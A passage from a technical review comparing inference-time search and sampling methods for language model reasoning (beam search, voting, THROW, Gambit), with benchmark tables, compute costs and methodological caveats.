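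The 272–409 figure is an upper estimate of what a careful implementation would need. Perplexity takes almost no compute, so comparing searches that differ only in using perplexity or the reward model shows that the reward model accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the total. Smirnov and colleagues counted the full text at every reward-model call, as in the "nothing stored" row of the first table. Storing the reward model's prefixes would remove most of that compute. Even then, the searches would use several times as much compute as best-of-8, because the perplexity searches already do.

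#### A task where beam search wins

*Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling for Grammar-Constrained Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports the opposite result for small models that translate questions into database queries. Beam search beat voting at matched budgets when a grammar forced every output to be a valid query.

It offers two explanations. The grammar removes most of the variety in the candidates' wording, and voting depends on variety. A weak model under this constraint also tends to produce samples that agree on the same wrong result, which then wins the vote. The outputs of a restricted template blank also have little variety, so this is the closest evidence that search suits such blanks better than voting. This result fits the finding by Fadeeva and colleagues that samples of short answers often repeat, while the hypotheses in a beam are always distinct.

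The same researchers had first run exploratory tests on parts of the development set. These generally favoured voting, so relying on them alone would have led to the wrong choice of method.

### Sampling first and searching only on hard questions

Suh and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called THROW, published at EACL 2026, a language-technology conference. It works in two stages.

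1. Write N beginnings of 350 tokens each, independently, and score them with a process reward model.
2. Count the share of beginnings that score 0.9 or less. If the share exceeds a set threshold, treat the question as hard, and otherwise as easy.
3. For an easy question, finish only the best few beginnings.
4. For a hard question, take the most promising beginnings, write one or more continuations of each, and finish those.
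5. Return the finished trace with the highest score.

In both cases, at most N/2 traces continue past the first stage, and the method calls the reward model far less often than a beam search does. Suh and colleagues write the costs of the two older methods as

best-of-N: N × C_policy + N × C_PRM

beam search: N × C_policy + S × N × C_PRM

where C_policy is the cost of writing one full trace, C_PRM is the cost of one call to the reward model, and S is the number of scoring rounds. This formula flatters beam search, because it assumes that the search writes only as much text as N traces. In the experiments, beam search wrote roughly three to four times as many tokens as best-of-N, much of it in steps that the search then dropped.

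The table shows accuracy in percent and time per question in seconds for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with N = 16. AMC23 is a set of problems from an American school competition.

| Method | MATH-500 | Time | AMC23 | Time | AIME 2024 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 79 | 54.6 | 65 | 97.8 | 20 | 136.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 79 | 8.9 | 49 | 12.7 | 16 | 15.0 |
| THROW | 79 | 7.1 | 53 | 7.7 | 17 | 8.5 |

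Beam search took six to nine times as long as best-of-16. The gap in time was larger than the gap in tokens because beam search stops for scoring. Averaged over three values of N and three benchmarks, THROW was 1.51 times as fast as best-of-N and 11.86 times as fast as beam search. It generated 37.1% fewer tokens than best-of-N and 79.3% fewer than beam search. Its average accuracy was 2.4 points higher than best-of-N's and within 2.2 points of beam search's.

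Although the averages obscure it, beam search was worth its compute on one benchmark, AMC23, where it beat THROW by 12 points, or about five of the 40 problems. With a smaller writer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, beam search led THROW by only two points on AMC23 and trailed it by seven on AIME 2024, so it's hard to say how general the advantage is.

Two features of the experiment favour THROW. Suh and colleagues tried many combinations of its settings and chose one for MATH-500 and another for the two competition sets, apparently based on results on those same benchmarks. They also processed one question at a time, which favours a method that finishes early because the graphics card can then start the next question.

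The hybrid, THROW, seems to depend less on a good reward model than full beam search does. When Suh and colleagues used a weaker reward model with N = 16 and the 1.5-billion-parameter writer, THROW scored on average 4.8 points higher than beam search and 6.7 points higher than best-of-N. Best-of-N and THROW both ran on an RTX A5000 graphics card, but beam search ran out of memory. Candidates with a common prefix save memory only if the software stores that prefix once.

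### Reasoning models search inside one trace

A reasoning model already tries alternatives on its own within a single trace, writing something like "Wait" or "Alternatively" when it switches approach. The abandoned attempt stays in the model's context, so it can influence the next one. When beam search drops a hypothesis, the surviving ones contain no record of why it failed.

Smirnov and colleagues compared several ways of spending extra compute on one such model, Qwen3-8B. "Longer thinking" makes the model continue when it would have stopped, up to three times. MUR, a 2025 method, samples extra candidates only at steps where the model is uncertain. HumanEval+ is a programming test. The last column again gives compute as a multiple of one trace.

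| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 75.6 | 64.4 | 79.3 | 1 |
| Longer thinking | 78.9 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 3–4 |
| Vote of 8 | 82.2 | 73.3 | – | 7–8 |
| Best-of-8, process reward model | 81.1 | 74.4 | 80.9 | 9–12 |
| MUR, scored by entropy | 74.4 | 65.6 | 88.8 | 47–72 |
| Beam search, process reward model | 71.1 | 66.7 | 84.8 | 313–497 |

On the competition problems, voting gained 7 to 9 points. Beam search lost 4.5 points on one set and gained 2.3 on the other, while using at least 60 times as much computation as voting. One possible reason is that false starts can be useful in a reasoning trace, and a judge that scores the latest steps may drop a hypothesis just before the model corrects the mistake. On programming, beam search beat a single trace by 5.5 points, but MUR gained 9.5 points with about a quarter of the computation.

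Beam search can help a larger reasoning model a little. With the reward model as judge, GPT-OSS-120B answered 73.2% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly using beam search, 72.2% using best-of-8 and 70.3% using one trace. The gain over one trace is about six of the 198 questions.

Agarwal and colleagues ran beam search on eight open models, scoring candidates by the model's own probability, and found no benefit from wider beams. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply at widths above 2. Two models without reasoning training declined more gently, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed level or declined. GPT-OSS-120B gained slightly from a search scored by a reward model, so the scorer probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

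#### When longer reasoning helps

More reasoning does not reliably produce better answers either. Agarwal and colleagues split each model's traces at the median length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones, using only problems that had both. Without this restriction, long traces would look worse because models write more on hard problems.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
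|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

On easy problems, the short traces were more accurate for all eight models. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's long traces were twice as accurate as its short ones, while DeepSeek-R1's long traces were less accurate. These are correlations, and a model may write a long trace because it cannot find a solution, so forcing it to write more may not have the same effect.

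#### Choosing how each step begins

Search can also steer a single reasoning trace. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) first had a larger model write the opening token of each step and a smaller model write the rest. The larger model's tokens made up 2.9% of the text, and accuracy rose by 6.2% on average.

Their method does this without the larger model at answering time. At every paragraph break, it pauses and tries a small set of opening words, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then", running the model for just one token on each. It scores each opening o as

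S(o) = potential(o) + λ × progress(o)

The potential comes from a small add-on trained to imitate the larger model's choice of opening. The progress term estimates how much of the solution the model would have completed after that opening, so it favours openings that move towards an answer. The method then picks an opening at random, with higher-scoring openings more likely to be chosen, and the model writes the rest of the step as usual.

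On four benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 4.0 points and that of the 7B version by 3.5 points, with about 22% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the smaller model went from 83.0% to 85.4% with half as much text. Part of the gain may come from more answers finishing within the 4,096-token cap that Ling and colleagues set. The unmodified models averaged around 2,000 tokens on the hardest sets, so some of their traces probably hit the cap. Another shortening method gained 2.1 points on the 1.5B model with a similar reduction in length.

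The search keeps only one trace and uses almost no compute on the alternatives. It uses less compute than any of the outside searches, but it requires training the two estimators for each model.

### Gambit: pruning and branching among 256 traces

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gambit, a beam search designed to suit reasoning models and keep a GPU busy. Gambit starts from ordinary voting and moves compute from weak traces to strong ones.

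1. Start 256 traces on the same question.
2. At each paragraph break, have a small neural network read the model's internal state and give a score between 0 and 1. A trace's score is the average over its paragraphs.
3. Once traces have passed a warm-up of 12,000 tokens, rank the live ones every 200 tokens.
4. Stop the 16 traces with the lowest scores.
5. Copy the 16 best traces that have written at least 12,000 tokens since they began. Each original continues, and its copy writes a different continuation from the same point, using the same stored prefix.
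6. When 256 traces have finished or none is still running, add up the scores of the traces behind each answer and return the answer with the highest total.

Gambit uses a warm-up because scores of early reasoning are unreliable. Copying a trace takes little compute because the new trace inherits everything up to the branching point. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, the median finished trace on AIME 2026 needed 5,200 newly generated tokens in Gambit and 14,500 in an ordinary vote.

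An experiment on a single hard AIME problem motivated the design. Yang and colleagues paused 64 traces midway and branched 64 new continuations from the highest-scoring one. Of these, 87.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 6.2% of independent traces, and branching used about half as many tokens. On another problem, branching raised the share of correct answers from 1.6% to 39.1%. The researchers chose hard problems on which the scorer found a good prefix, so these figures are not estimates of the typical gain.

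#### Results

The main tests used AIME, GPQA Diamond and HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Pruning only" refers to STEP, an earlier method that uses the same small scorer to stop weak traces when memory runs short but never replaces them.

| Model | Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
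| Qwen3-4B | Vote of 256 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Pruning only | 86.7 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gambit | 90.0 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Vote of 256 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Pruning only | 83.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gambit | 85.8 | 85.0 | 65.6 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | Vote of 256 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
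| Phi-4 14B | Pruning only | 87.5 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | Gambit | 88.3 | 90.0 | 58.3 | 75.8 | 77.1 |

Gambit's largest gain was on HMMT 2024 with Qwen3-4B, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 65.0% and tokens per question fell by 61%, from 7.62 million to 3.00 million. Pruning alone reached 61.7%, so branching added 3.3 points. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and test, Gambit scored 3.5 points above the vote and 1.4 points above pruning alone. The paper's headline gain of 6.7 points over pruning methods on HMMT 2024 is measured against DeepConf, a different and weaker pruning method.

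The token savings also depend on the baseline. Adding traces to a vote brings diminishing returns, so a vote over 256 traces is an inefficient use of tokens. On HMMT 2024, a vote over about 100 traces would have used the same 3 million tokens and might have been nearly as accurate as 256, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

Using fewer tokens did not always save time. With Phi-4 on HMMT 2024, Gambit used 1.72 million tokens per question and took 1,623 seconds, while pruning alone used 2.75 million tokens and took 1,197 seconds. Gambit was slower because it keeps more long traces going, and the tokens within a trace must be generated one after another. Both were much faster than the vote, which took 3,848 seconds. Scoring and bookkeeping took less than 1% of Gambit's running time. Most of the tests took about 20 to 36 minutes per question on an Nvidia B300, one of the most powerful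 graphics cards available, so the method makes sense only for questions that justify that much computation.

The warm-up limits how much branching can help on shorter problems. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B's traces in the vote averaged about 8,900 tokens, so many probably finished before branching could start. Gambit beat the vote on GPQA by only 0.8 to 2.0 points.

### When many traces share one mistake

The votes in Gambit are not independent. If the search branches repeatedly from a prefix with an early error, dozens of traces inherit the error and then vote for answers that follow from it. Zhu and colleagues found that most first errors occur in the first 30% of a trace. Qwen3-4B's traces on HMMT 2024 averaged about 30,000 tokens, so branching starts roughly 40% of the way through. By then a typical failed trace already contains its first error, and Gambit relies on the scorer to detect it.

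The pool can also narrow quickly. If the same 16 traces stay at the top of the ranking, each round replaces 16 others with copies of them, and after 15 rounds, or 3,000 tokens, all 256 traces descend from those 16.

Yang and colleagues ran into a more extreme version of this. When a graphics card runs out of memory, the software stops some traces to make room. If the search counts these traces as missing, it refills the pool from the one or two best prefixes, memory fills up again, and the cycle repeats until nearly every trace descends from a couple of prefixes and accuracy collapses. They fixed this by keeping the stopped traces in the ranking until they fall into the bottom 16, so that the pool still counts as full and each round makes its normal exchange of 16 for 16.

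Other safeguards slow the narrowing. A new copy cannot be a parent until it has written 12,000 tokens, and the program can raise a copy's temperature to make it differ more from the original. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of traces exchanged, the interval between rounds and the length of the warm-up on AIME 2025, and found no sharp drops in accuracy.

#### One problem in detail

The printed example of a Gambit run is AIME 2025 problem 12, which asks for the average number of pieces when two perpendicular diameters and 25 random chords cut up a disk. One trace with a high score, 0.610, answered 203 instead of the correct 204 because it left the undivided disk out of its count. A copy that branched off late inherited 31,404 of its tokens and wrote 3,649 more, in which it tested the formula with no chords, found the missing region and answered 204.

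This is a best case for branching, but 204 won the weighted vote narrowly, by 24.02 to 21.81, and only 42 of the 256 finished traces reached that answer. The scorer rated the wrong parent nearly as high as the copy that corrected it (0.632), so it did little here to separate right from wrong.

An ordinary vote among 512 traces failed on the same problem, using 13 times as many new tokens. The answer 487/3 won with 90 votes, followed by 637/3 with 59 and 204 with 34. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so discarding the answers that break this rule would have put 204 first without any search. Restricting a template's answer blank to whole numbers is a similar check that takes almost no compute.

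#### How much the results vary

On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B, Gambit leads pruning alone by 3.3 points, which is one problem in a 30-problem set. Many of the scores in the table fall between multiples of 3.3, which suggests they are averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Smirnov and colleagues reported standard deviations over three runs of 6.2 points for a single trace, 5.8 for a vote of eight and 9.4 for beam search with the reward model.

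The consistency of Gambit's results is better evidence than the size of any one gain. Gambit beat pruning alone in 12 of the 15 combinations and tied it in the other three. With a second scorer that Yang and colleagues trained to use the whole history of a trace, Gambit beat pruning in all ten comparisons. The choice of scorer still mattered a good deal. On HMMT 2024, the new scorer raised Gambit's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.4% for the DeepSeek model but lowered it from 65.0% to 61.7% for Qwen3-4B.
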